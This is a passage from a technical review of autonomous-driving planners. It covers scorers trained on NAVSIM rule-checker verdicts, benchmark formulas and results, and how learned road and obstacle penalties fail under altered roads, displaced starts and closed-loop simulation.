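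Stricter enforcement has drawbacks. *GuidedWAM* (Su, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of keeping three existing world action models on the road without retraining them. One adjusts the trajectory away from the predicted road edge at each step while the model generates it. The other moves the finished trajectory back inside the drivable area. In scenes with shifted starting positions, correcting the finished trajectory reduced road departures by five to nine percentage points, compared with one to three for adjusting during generation. But it also lowered a comfort score based on successive plans by about seven points, compared with at most 1.6, and its largest corrections moved the trajectory by more than two metres. In an eighth of the scenes where it intervened, it found no acceptable trajectory, so a system that enforces a constraint needs a fallback for such cases.

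### What companies say about deployed systems

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard validation layer that verifies the trajectories produced by a generative model. Waymo (2026) adds that this layer monitors every proposed trajectory and is itself based on AI, so it is more than a list of hand-written rules. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of onboard software, argues that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky because even the best models "still hallucinate".

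Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, describes a more explicit division in undated posts on its website. It encodes firm traffic rules, such as stopping at red lights, as invariants that the system must obey, and learns other behaviour from expert drivers. Aurora's *AI Alignment* calls the design a Proposer-Ranker architecture, in which the system first proposes a broad set of behaviours. The design is similar to the generate-and-score planners described here.

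These accounts are evidence of how the companies design their systems, but not of how well the checks work. Sadat and colleagues note that the industry commonly adds a second system to catch perception errors, but that when two separately trained systems disagree, it isn't easy to decide which one to trust. If the car brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle, it responds to more real obstacles but also stops for both systems' false alarms.

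## Training scorers on the verdicts of a rule checker

A rule checker can judge any trajectory, whereas demonstrations don't show how bad each alternative to the driver's trajectory is. The checker uses the annotated map and the recorded movements of other road users, including those after the planning moment, to determine whether the car would have hit something or left the road. Since 2024, many developers have run candidate trajectories through a checker offline and trained the scorer to predict its verdicts from sensor data. On the road, the scorer works without the checker, the annotations or any knowledge of the future.

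### The NAVSIM score

The scorers discussed here learn from the checker that belongs to NAVSIM. In *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, the planner receives the sensor data once and commits to a trajectory for four seconds. A simulated controller steers a simple model of the car along that trajectory while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The program then computes five values and combines them:

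score = NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| NC | No at-fault collision | 1 for none, 0.5 for hitting a static object, 0 for hitting a road user |
| DAC | Drivable-area compliance | 1 if the car stays in the drivable area, otherwise 0 |
| EP | Progress along the route | Distance covered, as a share of what the rule-based planner PDM-Closed could safely cover, up to 1 |
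| TTC | Time to collision | 0 if the car would hit another vehicle within a set time at constant speed and heading, otherwise 1 |
| C | Comfort | 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within limits |

Published results average this score over all scenes and multiply it by 100. Suppose a parked van blocks half of the lane:

| Candidate | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the van within the road | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
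| Brake behind the van | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Pass with two wheels on the verge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A candidate that leaves the road scores zero, which works as a constraint as long as some other candidate scores above zero. Hitting a static object only halves the score, so that term is a penalty. If every candidate leaves the road or hits a road user, they all score zero, and the formula doesn't rank putting a wheel on the verge above hitting a pedestrian. Demonstrations don't settle how to rank such candidates either.

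The standard test has 12,146 scenes, and the training set has about 103,000. Human drivers score 94.8 on the test, with a perfect 100 for both collisions and drivable area. Those two scores are perfect because the benchmark, to remove annotation errors, drops every scene in which the human's trajectory scores below 80, and any at-fault collision or road departure would bring the score below that threshold. The test therefore contains no scene in which the checker marks the human's trajectory as breaking either rule.

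### What version 2 adds

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, extended the formula for the benchmark's second version:

score = NC · DAC · DDC · TLC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The new factors DDC and TLC penalise driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights. LK measures lane keeping. HC and EC replace the old comfort term. HC also considers the car's recent motion, and EC measures whether successive plans are consistent.

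Version 2 also ignores a fault if the human driver committed it in the same scene. A driver may have crossed into the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle, and a planner that does the same shouldn't lose its whole score. But the exemption covers every candidate in the scene, so if the driver clipped a kerb, a candidate that runs along the pavement also gets full marks for staying in the drivable area. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the exemption may hide real failures, since human driving isn't always safe.

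Other vehicles now react too, following a simple rule for keeping their distance, but pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements. A second stage tests the planner again on rendered camera images from shifted positions, and the final score is the product of the two stages' scores. Across 83 planners, this two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop scores, compared with 0.83 for a single stage.

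Many papers apply the new formula to the old test scenes and skip the second stage, a practice Cao and colleagues discourage. The resulting scores aren't comparable with those from the full two-stage test. For example, the first stage of DriveSTA scores 91.2 on the old scenes and 50.8 on the full test.

### From verdicts to predictions

For each candidate and each yes-or-no rule, the checker supplies a label y, which is 1 if the candidate complies and 0 if it doesn't. The scorer outputs a prediction ŷ between 0 and 1, and training usually reduces the cross-entropy:

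loss = −y · log ŷ − (1 − y) · log(1 − ŷ)

If a candidate leaves the road, the loss is 2.3 when the scorer predicts 0.9 for compliance and 0.1 when it predicts 0.1. Each candidate has its own target, so the loss can correct a bad candidate without comparing it to the human's trajectory, regardless of how often drivers choose similar ones.

Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the share of compliant cases. If the camera images don't show exactly where the road edge is, and the car would stay on the road in three out of four such cases, the best prediction is 0.75. The planner then multiplies the predictions just as the checker multiplies the true values.

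In the van example, braking scores 0.71. Passing the van scores 0.96 if the car stays on the road, so its predicted score is 0.96 times the probability of staying on the road, which exceeds 0.71 when that probability is above about 74%. Even a scorer with perfectly accurate probabilities would therefore rank passing above braking when the risk of leaving the road is as high as about 26%. Auto-JEPA's filter would only lower that limit to 20%.

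### Scoring a fixed vocabulary

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the fixed-vocabulary scorer in *Hydra-MDP* on both human driving and rule-based evaluators, and gave it a separate output, or head, for each measure. Hydra-MDP won the 2024 NAVSIM challenge against 142 other teams, while most researchers were training planners to output one trajectory. *NAVSIM* concludes that the field should reassess sampling and scoring.

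Hydra-MDP scored 91.3 on the benchmark's leaderboard, and TransFuser, the imitation planner it extends, scored 83.9. The difference was smaller, 86.5 to 84.0, in a comparison by Li and colleagues in which all planners had the same type of image network. The drivable-area score in that comparison rose from 92.8 to 96.0, so the share of plans that left the road fell from about 7% to 4%.

A fixed vocabulary is convenient for training because the checker has to label each trajectory only once per scene. DriveSuprim, a later planner of this type, has 8,192 trajectories, which still makes about 840 million labels for the standard training set. Li and colleagues object that the vocabulary is the same for every scene, so whether any of its trajectories runs close to the road edge in a given scene is a matter of chance.

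GTRS (Generalized Trajectory Scoring, 2025) has the same lead author as Hydra-MDP and makes the vocabulary dense enough that some trajectories are likely to fall near any boundary. During training it uses dropout, which randomly omits information so that the scorer generalises better. It also adds a generator that proposes trajectories for each scene. Li and colleagues point out that larger vocabularies take more computation to label and score. Kirby and colleagues measured about 400 milliseconds per plan for a large version of GTRS and 110 for their own DrivoR, although part of the difference comes from the much larger image network in GTRS.

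ZTRS has the same lead author but was trained without human demonstrations. The scores below come from a leaderboard snapshot that Cao and colleagues took in March 2026, and they are for the original recorded views in version 2's harder test.

| Planner | What it learns from | Avoiding collisions | Drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | Human trajectories | 96.2 | 79.5 | 84.1 |
| ZTRS | Rule checker | 98.8 | 97.5 | 66.6 |
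| DrivoR | Both | 99.1 | 98.2 | 75.4 |

ZTRS left the road in 2.5% of these scenes and LTF in about 20%. The planners also differ in their image networks and candidates, so the training signal doesn't explain the whole difference. But ZTRS's scorer was never trained to score human trajectories higher, so its road penalty must come from the checker. ZTRS's low progress score suggests imitation mainly helps a planner keep up a normal pace.

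### Scoring the planner's own proposals

DrivoR's generator learns from human trajectories, and its scorer learns from the checker's verdicts on the 64 proposals. The scorer has six heads, one for each part of the score. DrivoR scored 90.0 on validation scenes with six heads and 88.2 with a single head that predicted the total. Kirby and colleagues think the combined formula is harder to learn than its parts. Separate heads also let developers change the weight of each part without retraining. For the harder test, Kirby and colleagues tuned these weights on seven scenes, which made the car safer but reduced its progress.

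DrivoR scored 93.7 on the standard test and 94.6 after training on another 134,000 simulated scenes. An experiment by Kirby and colleagues shows how the formula can shape driving. They gave the generator a second target, a longer human trajectory compressed into the same number of seconds, which encourages faster driving. This raised the version 1 score from 90.0 to 90.6 but lowered the version 2 score on a small validation set from 39.4 to 37.8.

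### Samples graded across the road edge

A good generator seldom proposes a trajectory that is only just wrong, which causes a problem for the scorer. Li and colleagues found that on the training scenes, 8.4% of MeanFuser's proposals had an at-fault collision and 8.9% left the road. For DiffusionDrive, the shares were 16.6% and 15.8%. The labels also change abruptly at the boundary, so two trajectories a few centimetres apart can have opposite labels even though the scorer's inputs are almost the same.

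Li and colleagues therefore made their own examples by bending the human's trajectory towards the nearest road edge. The sideways shift starts at zero and grows with the distance s along the path:

shift = δ · x²(3 − 2x), where x = s / 10 metres, up to a maximum of 1

The car has shifted sideways by half of δ after 5 metres and by the full δ after 10. Each scene gets up to four versions, one just inside the edge and three outside. If the human driver kept 2 metres of clearance, the closest corner of the car ends up 0.6 metres inside the edge in the first version and 0.2, 0.5 and 1 metre outside it in the others.

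A second set moves the car forward along its own path towards the vehicle ahead. In one version the bumpers come within half a metre of each other, and in the other three the car overlaps the vehicle by 0.2, 0.6 or 1 metre. The simulated controller smooths out very small deviations, so Li and colleagues simulate a range of values of δ and choose the smallest that reaches the intended distance.

They then trained new scorers for the two planners without changing the planners. To separate the effect of the design from that of extra data, they also trained scorers with the same number of random samples. The results are averages over three training runs, scored with version 2's formula on the standard test scenes.

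| Training samples | DiffusionDrive: total | DiffusionDrive: drivable area | MeanFuser: total | MeanFuser: drivable area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's proposals | 89.71 | 97.52 | 90.12 | 97.95 |
| With random samples | 89.72 | 97.54 | 90.22 | 97.98 |
| With graded samples | 90.05 | 97.70 | 90.41 | 98.27 |

Random samples had almost no effect on DiffusionDrive and gave about a third of the improvement on MeanFuser. They changed neither planner's drivable-area score by more than 0.03. Samples graded towards the road edge produced the whole drivable-area gain on their own. For DiffusionDrive, samples graded towards the vehicle ahead likewise produced the whole improvement in collisions. The gains came with slightly lower scores for progress and lane keeping.

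The share of MeanFuser's chosen plans that failed a collision or drivable-area check fell from 3.70% to 3.35%, or about 43 fewer failures across the 12,146 test scenes. Nearly all of the improvement was in road departures, which fell from 2.05% to 1.73%. Examples on both sides of the boundary evidently help, but most of the errors remain.

The scorer cannot avoid some of those errors, because the candidate set may contain nothing better. The oracle score, which is the highest score the checker gives any candidate in the set, measures this limit. Regret is the oracle score minus the score of the chosen candidate. With graded samples, MeanFuser's regret fell from 4.2 to 3.9 points and DiffusionDrive's from 6.2 to 5.8.

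### How DriveSTA builds its training set

DriveSTA, the planner in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, uses the checker to train the generator as well as the scorer. For each scene, a search program creates alternatives by moving the end of the human's trajectory by some offset u and shifting the earlier positions smoothly to match:

new position = human's position + (6r⁵ − 15r⁴ + 10r³) · u

Here r runs from 0 at the first planned position to 1 at the last. If u is 3 metres back and 1 metre to the left, the last position moves by that much, the midpoint moves by half as much, and the first position doesn't change. Because the times stay fixed, the formula also changes the car's speed.

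The search starts with 3,072 offsets per scene and can extend to 32,768. It spreads a quarter of its attempts widely and concentrates the rest around offsets that have already scored well. The checker scores every attempt, and the program stores 3,072 trajectories per scene from across the score range. Of the 317 million stored trajectories from real scenes, 49% score 100 and 34% score zero.

The best of these become new targets for the generator. Each must have full marks for collisions, drivable area, time to collision, comfort and driving direction, and the targets must differ from each other by at least 25 centimetres on average. This leaves 2.61 million targets in about 96,000 scenes. In 55% of those scenes, at least one target scores higher than the human trajectory. Nearly all human trajectories with a score below 95 lose points only for progress, so the targets that outscore them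 mostly do so by getting further along the route.

The scorer learns from both good and bad trajectories. In each training scene, it receives the generator's 64 current proposals, which the checker has just labeled, and 64 stored trajectories. Eight of the stored trajectories normally have a score of zero. A second stage of the planner then refines all 64 proposals and scores them again.

### The chosen plan and the best available plan

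The second stage of DriveSTA scored 95.1 on the standard test after training on real scenes, and 95.6 with 129,000 simulated scenes added. Both scores are above the human drivers' 94.8. The 95.6 version scores higher than the humans on progress, with 93.4 against 87.5, but it leaves the road in about 0.9% of scenes, or roughly 110. It scores 99.3 for collisions and 99.1 for drivable area, while the human trajectories have perfect scores on both.

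The first stage shows where the remaining errors arise:

| First-stage training | Chosen plan | Best available | Regret | Chosen plan scores zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human trajectories as targets | 93.92 | 99.31 | 5.39 | 2.19% |
| With scored alternatives | 94.76 | 99.75 | 4.99 | 1.86% |
| With simulated scenes and a ranking loss | 95.09 | 99.78 | 4.68 | 1.65% |

In the second row, the average best plan scores 99.75, so at most 0.25% of scenes had only zero-score candidates. The scorer chose a zero-score plan in 1.86% of scenes, or about 226. So in at least 1.6% of scenes, it chose a zero-score plan when an acceptable one was available. These failures account for up to 1.9 of the 5 points of regret, and the rest comes from smaller losses, such as slow progress.

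Adding stored failures didn't clearly help the scorer. With the other settings fixed, replaying the stored trajectories lowered the chosen plan's score from 94.53 to 94.42 and raised the share of zero-score choices from 2.03% to 2.15%. This seems to conflict with the gain from graded samples. It may be because DriveSTA selects its stored failures by score, and a trajectory that misses the road by ten centimetres scores zero, just like one that misses it by three metres. The difference is also too small to be sure of, since each setup was trained only once and the standard deviation between TransFuser's training runs was 0.56 points.

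The order of the top planners is uncertain too. FPD-Drive-Pro scored 95.5 and DriveZero-Scale 95.3, close enough to 95.6 that another training run could reverse the order. DriveSTA's result is also the highest from 17 versions saved during training, all evaluated on the test itself. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* calls the standard test "largely saturated". It reports five retrainings of DrivoR in which the test was not used to select a version. They averaged 46.3 on the harder two-stage test, two points below the published figure.

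### A learned approximation of a known rule

Constraint inference means working out an unknown rule from behaviour. Developers who train a scorer on verdicts already have the rule as a program, but they need a model that can apply it without a perfect map or a recording of the next four seconds. Kirby and colleagues describe their scorer as learning to mimic an oracle. These scorers don't "recover" constraints in the sense of discovering them from human driving.

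Scorers trained on a rule checker's verdicts do learn to recognise violations from sensor data, which is useful in a car without an HD map. DriveSTA tested this directly by hiding the recent video from the second-stage scorer while keeping the candidates the same. The chosen plans scored 3.2 points lower. The scorer was therefore using the scene, not just favouring trajectories with a typical shape.

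The scorer can't learn about dangers that the checker leaves out. In version 1, vehicles behind the car don't react, and the checker doesn't count a rear-end collision as the car's fault. A plan that brakes hard in front of a close follower can therefore get the maximum score for avoiding collisions. The recorded traffic also can't give way, so the checker reports some false collisions, as in the NMP tests. Version 2's reactive traffic reduces this problem in testing, but the DriveSTA models tested on version 2 were trained on version 1's labels.

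Annotations cause similar errors. *NAVSIM* lists missing object classes, inaccurate boxes and a lack of road elevation among the limits of its data. An object without a box adds no collision penalty, much like the fallen tree that P3's occupancy classes didn't cover. If an annotator draws the road edge 20 centimetres too far out, the checker labels a car with a wheel on the grass as compliant, and training rewards the scorer for giving the same verdict. The check also covers only four seconds, so a plan that ends on the road but heading straight for the verge can still get full marks for the drivable area.

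Other errors come from the scorer itself. They are hardest to avoid near a boundary, where a small change in the trajectory reverses the label. For example, DriveSTA's refinement stage is meant to improve proposals, but in a sample of 128 scenes it reduced the scores of 146 proposals to zero, out of 3,958 that had scored at least 95.

Scorers also do best on the kind of candidate they were trained on. The first-stage scorer selected better trajectories from the initial proposals than the second-stage scorer (94.4 against 93.9), but worse ones from the refined proposals (93.5 against 94.7). Both learned from the same checker, so the differences come from how accurately each predicted its verdicts on those candidates.

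## Where learned road and obstacle penalties fail

A planner can choose a bad trajectory even when the scorer rates nearly every candidate correctly, because it follows only the one with the lowest estimated cost. Overestimating a bad trajectory's cost does no harm, but underestimating it can send the car off the road. These errors become more common when the road, the car's position or the candidates differ from those in training.

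### The cheapest candidate is often an underestimate

Suppose a candidate set contains a few good trajectories and 1,000 that leave the road or hit something. For each bad one, there is a 0.1% chance that the scorer underestimates its cost so badly that it beats every good candidate. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bad trajectory wins is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Even if the scorer handles 99.9% of bad trajectories correctly, the planner would make a bad choice in 63% of scenes with 1,000 bad candidates. With 64 bad candidates, it would do so in about 6% of scenes.

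Picking the plan with the lowest estimated cost also makes that plan look better than it is. If 1,000 candidates all have a true cost of 10, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate averages about 6.8. With ten candidates, it averages about 8.5.

Real errors are correlated. Two trajectories 20 centimetres apart cross the same verge, and the scorer scores both from the same image features. If the 1,000 bad candidates fall into 20 groups whose members always share an error, there are only 20 independent chances of a mistake, and the risk drops to 2%. If all 1,000 share one error, it drops to 0.1%. But shared errors are harder to fix, because a scorer that treats a verge as road gives a low penalty to every candidate that crosses it, and generating more candidates doesn't help.

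Kirby and colleagues found that the score plateaued between 64 and 128 candidates. If errors were independent, doubling the set would nearly double the risk of a bad choice. The plateau therefore suggests that many errors are shared, although better candidates in the larger set could also have offset the extra mistakes.

In DriveSTA, selection limited the benefit of better candidates. Training the second stage on scored alternatives instead of human trajectories raised the average score of the best available candidate from 96.9 to 99.8. The chosen plan's score rose only from 93.2 to 94.8, so regret, the gap between the two, grew from 3.7 to 5.0 points.

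One remedy is to train the scorer on the order of the leading candidates as well as on their individual scores. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* does this with a loss for each pair in which candidate i is better than candidate j:

pair loss = (Jᵢ − Jⱼ) · log(1 + exp(−(Ĵᵢ − Ĵⱼ) / 0.05))

J is the rule checker's score and Ĵ is the scorer's prediction of it. The loss counts only pairs in which at least one candidate ranks in the top eight by either score, since mistakes among lower-ranked candidates don't affect the choice. If two candidates have J values of 0.9 and 0.6 but Ĵ values of 0.80 and 0.85, the loss is 0.39. Swapping the two predictions reduces it to 0.09.

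In DriveSTA's first stage, this ranking loss lowered the chosen plan's score by 0.34 points when training used only real scenes and raised it by 0.26 points when training included simulated ones. Each figure comes from a single training run. When *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* retrained a one-camera version of DrivoR five times, scores on the same test had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so neither change is strong evidence that the loss helps or hurts.

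### Bends the car has not reached yet

A model that receives a map may still not use it much. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, tested this on models that forecast where a vehicle will go over the next three seconds. They took recorded scenes and bent the road ahead of the vehicle, leaving the road behind it unchanged. A map point x metres ahead and y metres to the side moves to

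new y = y + f(x − 5 m)

The function f is zero for negative values, so the bend starts 5 metres ahead of the vehicle. It can produce a single turn, two opposite turns or a series of ripples. To keep the scene physically possible, the program slows the vehicle's recorded approach if it exceeds the speed at which tyres would lose grip:

v_max = √(μgR)

R is the radius of the tightest part of the bend, g is gravity and μ is the friction coefficient, set to 0.7. For a radius of 30 metres, the maximum speed is about 14 metres per second. For each scene, the program tries different bends and keeps the one that puts the most predicted points off the road.

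| Predictor | Predictions that leave the road, original scenes | Worst altered version of each scene |
|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% |

For each of the three learned predictors, more than 60% of the scenes can be altered so that the prediction leaves the road. These are worst cases, so the figure doesn't measure the failure rate on ordinary bends. The bends are still plausible, since the rule-based model followed them without error. Bahari and colleagues also found similar roads in Paris, Hong Kong, New York and New Mexico, and LaneGCN failed there too.

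A suspected reason for these failures is that the models mostly extrapolate a vehicle's past movement. In most recordings, a vehicle's recent path and speed indicate what it will do next, so a model can do well in training without using much information about the road. In the altered scenes, the road bends ahead of a vehicle that has not yet started to turn, so its past movement does not indicate the turn.

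Reliance on past movement is probably not the whole explanation, because a model trained without it still didn't learn to follow unfamiliar bends. *Stay on Track* (Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of hiding past movement from LaneGCN. On roads with two opposite turns, the original model gave a combined probability of 64% to trajectories that left the road. Hiding the history in half of the training examples reduced this only to 60%, and removing it entirely raised it to 69%.

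Changing the coordinates worked much better. Hallgarten and colleagues expressed every position as a distance along a lane's centreline and a sideways offset from it, so a bent road is straight in the model's input. The off-road probability fell from 64% to 3.5%, although on the original scenes the average error of the best of six predictions rose from 0.65 to 0.74 metres. But an untrained formula that assumes constant acceleration had an off-road probability of 1.1% in these coordinates, compared with 58% in ordinary ones. Most of the robustness therefore comes from the coordinates, much as lane-based candidates keep a planner on the road whatever its cost function has learned.

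Changes to training have helped less. When Bahari and colleagues trained LaneGCN further on altered scenes, its off-road rate fell from 66% to 46%. Rahimi and Alahi (2024), in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, added a loss for leaving the road:

off-road loss = average over the predicted trajectories of Σₜ max(φₜ + m, 0)

Here φₜ is the distance from the road edge at time t, negative on the road and positive off it, and m is a safety margin. With a margin of half a metre, a point 1 metre off the road adds 1.5 to the loss, and a point 2 metres inside adds nothing. The loss applies to every predicted trajectory, whereas standard training corrects only the one closest to the recorded path, so the others can run off the road. Combined with two other losses, for driving direction and variety, it reduced the average off-road error by 47% on original scenes and 37% on altered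 ones. This error measures how far predictions stray from the road, so the reductions aren't directly comparable with the off-road rates above.

The strongest result comes from building the road edges into the output. Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, extract the left and right boundaries of every permitted driving direction from an HD map. Their network then outputs only a weight w between 0 and 1 for each pair of boundary points:

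path point = w · left boundary point + (1 − w) · right boundary point

Every path point therefore lies between the two boundaries. A second output sets the acceleration, and a steering formula turns the path into a trajectory that a vehicle could follow. In 100 altered scenes, this method reduced the off-road rate from 66% to 1%, and the remaining departures came from small errors in smoothing the boundaries. On ordinary scenes, the best of six predictions was slightly less accurate, with an average error of 0.95 metres compared with 0.88.

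Extracting paths from the map constrains them only to the road as mapped. If the road edge has moved since the last survey, every path follows the old edge. Extraction also failed in 0.28% of scenes because the maps had gaps or missing lanes.

These models all predict another vehicle's movement and output trajectories directly. They don't assign costs to candidates, so the 66% figure is not a failure rate for planning costs. A scorer might reject the same off-road trajectory if a generator proposed it. But the results show that supplying a map during training doesn't ensure a network will use it on an unfamiliar road. The same problem could affect a cost volume like NMP's, which receives its road edges from a map.

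### Starting from a displaced position

A car that has drifted towards the kerb needs a different plan from one in the middle of its lane, but recordings of competent drivers contain few examples of cars in that position. The second stage of NAVSIM's later version tests such cases by having the planner replan from various positions and headings that a car might have reached after the first four seconds. The benchmark renders the camera images for these positions with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs fitted to the recorded images. Cao and colleagues give more weight to the starting positions closest to where the planner's first plan ended.

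The harder test set has 450 original scenes and 5,462 rendered continuations. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* lists the drivable-area scores of several planners, where 100 means no plan leaves the road. "Scale" marks versions trained with extra data.

| Planner | Original scenes | Rendered continuations | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveFuture | 99.8 | 87.5 | 12.3 |
| DriveSTA, first stage | 97.3 | 87.3 | 10.0 |
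| DriveZero | 98.9 | 89.2 | 9.7 |
| DrivoR | 95.1 | 88.4 | 6.7 |
| DrivoR-Scale | 98.2 | 91.6 | 6.6 |
| DriveSTA-Scale, first stage | 98.2 | 92.0 | 6.2 |
| DriveZero-Scale | 99.3 | 95.6 | 3.7 |

DriveFuture left the road in 0.2% of cases when it started from recorded positions and in 12.5% when it started from displaced ones. It had the highest original score in the table but the second-lowest score on the continuations. A near-perfect record from a human driver's position is therefore weak evidence of how a planner will drive from a metre to the side.

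Flaws in the rendered images could also lower the scores. A planner that misreads blurred edges or floating fragments might have done well with a real camera in the same place. These flaws cannot explain why PDM-Closed dropped from 98.8 to 90.6, because that rule-based planner uses the true map and objects instead of rendered images.

MemoryDrivoR, from *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026), provides a second check. It replaces DrivoR's camera images with stored features from earlier drives through the same place. Its drivable-area score dropped from 95.8 to 89.1, while the camera-based DrivoR's score dropped from 95.8 to 86.4 in the paper's own run.

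The camera-based version lost 9.4 points from displaced starts, and the memory-based version, MemoryDrivoR, lost 6.7. Displaced starts are therefore harder even without rendered images. Rendering might explain the remaining 2.7 points, but this is uncertain because MemoryDrivoR also drives more slowly. Staying on the road is still possible from most of these starts, since DriveZero-Scale did so in 95.6% of cases.

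Training on more varied scenes helps. DrivoR's score on the continuations rose from 88.4 to 92.2 with 65,000 simulated scenes added, and to 91.6 with 134,000. DriveSTA improved from 87.3 to 92.0 and DriveZero from 89.2 to 95.6. Because much of the added data is simulated, part of the gain may come from the models adapting to artificial images.

The extra data also made successive plans less consistent. On the continuations, DriveSTA's consistency score fell from 70.6 to 32.3, and DrivoR's fell from 76.2 to 44.7 with the larger set. A planner can keep each plan on the road but still switch between different plans, which would make the car jerk from side to side.

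Longer training on recorded positions can worsen a planner's performance from displaced starts. Kirby and colleagues found that DrivoR's score on recorded positions improved up to 25 passes through the training data, while its score on a two-stage validation set of seven scenes fell as training continued. They stopped training after ten passes for the second test. With so few scenes this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the planner becoming increasingly specialised to the human driver's position.

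### When the candidates change

DriveSTA has one scorer trained on initial candidate trajectories and another trained on refined ones. When researchers swapped the scorers between fixed candidate sets, each chose better plans than the other from the type of candidates it was trained on. In a sample of 128 scenes, refinement raised the mean score of all candidates from 75.2 to 81.1, but the scorer trained on initial candidates chose worse plans from the refined set than from the initial one. It had learned to judge the kinds of trajectories that the generator produced, and the refined ones have different shapes and errors.

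Giving the second-stage scorer features from recent video did not solve this problem. Hiding those features lowered the score of the plans it chose from the initial proposals by 4.4 points. But even with them, it chose worse plans from those proposals than the first-stage scorer, which had no video but had trained on the initial proposals.

DriveSTA addresses this by running the rule checker again after refinement and training the second scorer on the new results. This works as long as the generator is the same on the road as in training. Replacing the generator, adding emergency manoeuvres or smoothing the final trajectory changes the scorer's inputs, so engineers need to test the scorer again. Refining only the proposal with the highest predicted score is a poor shortcut. In the same 128 scenes, it averaged 89.5, while the best refined trajectory in each scene averaged 99.8.

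A scorer can also fail when it has too little information to tell candidates apart. When Löwens and colleagues adapted DrivoR to the simulator benchmark Bench2Drive, the versions without camera images often selected a stationary plan. NAVSIM's scoring formula shows how this can happen. A stationary plan on a clear road makes no progress but can get full marks for everything else, for a score of 7/12, or 0.58. A plan with 90% progress scores 0.96 if it causes no violation. If the scorer can't detect whether the way is clear, the moving plan's expected score is 0.96 times the probability of no violation, so standing still scores higher whenever that probability is below about 61%.

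In closed loop, a car that waits receives almost the same input at the next step, so the scorer ranks waiting highest again. Such a planner would have very low collision and road-departure rates even though the car doesn't move.

### Errors that accumulate in closed loop

Even a good planner has many chances to fail on a long drive. A planner that leaves the road in 1% of four-second periods will do so in about 14% of one-minute drives if the risk stays constant. In practice, one error raises the risk of the next. A slightly wide turn brings the car closer to the kerb at an unusual angle, and the scorer's input is then less like its training data.

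The photorealistic simulator HUGSIM tests this with 345 scenarios built from recorded drives. It requests a new plan every quarter of a second and renders the next images from the car's new position. Its HD-Score multiplies the share of the route completed by a driving-quality score covering collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. The planners below were not trained in HUGSIM.

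| Planner | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| DriveSTA, first stage | 73.8 | 41.0 | 20.7 | 25.7 | 36.9 |
| DriveSTA, second stage | 75.9 | 58.6 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 44.0 |
| FPD-Drive | 78.5 | 57.0 | 25.2 | 28.1 | 45.1 |
| DriveZero-Scale | 81.9 | 60.5 | 24.7 | 27.6 | 46.6 |
| DriveSTA-Scale, second stage | 75.2 | 61.5 | 27.6 | 27.3 | 46.7 |

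DriveSTA-Scale's second stage has the highest average, and it scored higher than the human drivers on NAVSIM's standard test. In HUGSIM, it completed an average of 56% of the route, and only 38% in the hard scenarios. The difference is too large to be explained by a few unlucky runs.

Refinement and rescoring helped in the medium and hard scenarios. In the Scale version, they improved the scores for collisions and time to collision, while comfort fell from 99.6 to 95.0. In the extreme scenarios, however, refinement reduced both the share of the route completed and the HD-Score, with or without the simulated training data. The combined scores don't separate runs that ended off the road from runs that ended in a collision, so we can't tell from them which penalty failed.

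Small differences between planners in this table mean little. Kirby and colleagues found faults in HUGSIM's code, including inconsistent acceleration limits in the comfort measure and a wrong heading passed to the controller. They corrected these and recomputed the scores in their comparison. Different teams have since run the simulator and published results, and *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* quotes the other planners' scores from their papers.

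Some of these scenarios are also less demanding than they seem. Löwens and colleagues used the 87 scenarios from nuScenes, which are based on only 12 mostly straight routes. The camera-based DrivoR scored 36.4, and MemoryDrivoR scored 32.2 even though it received no images of the current scene. Their scores were almost equal in the easy scenarios (84.6 and 83.6) but further apart in the hard ones (32.0 and 17.1).

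### Shortcuts through the car's own motion

Zeng and colleagues' baseline without sensors rarely collided, because the car's recent motion already reflects the human driver's reaction to traffic. A trained planner can rely on the same clue. This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a clue that works in its training data but isn't the reason for the correct behaviour.

Löwens and colleagues measured how much such clues help by changing DrivoR's inputs. All versions receive the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command. MemoryDrivoR also retrieves up to ten stored memories from within 20 metres, each from a different earlier drive. The memories show the road layout and how busy the place tends to be, but not where other vehicles are now. The table shows scores on NAVSIM's standard test.

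| Input besides the car's own motion | Avoiding collisions | Drivable area | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current camera images | 99.0 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| Memories of earlier drives | 98.3 | 98.5 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| Nothing | 96.1 | 85.6 | 62.8 | 72.9 |

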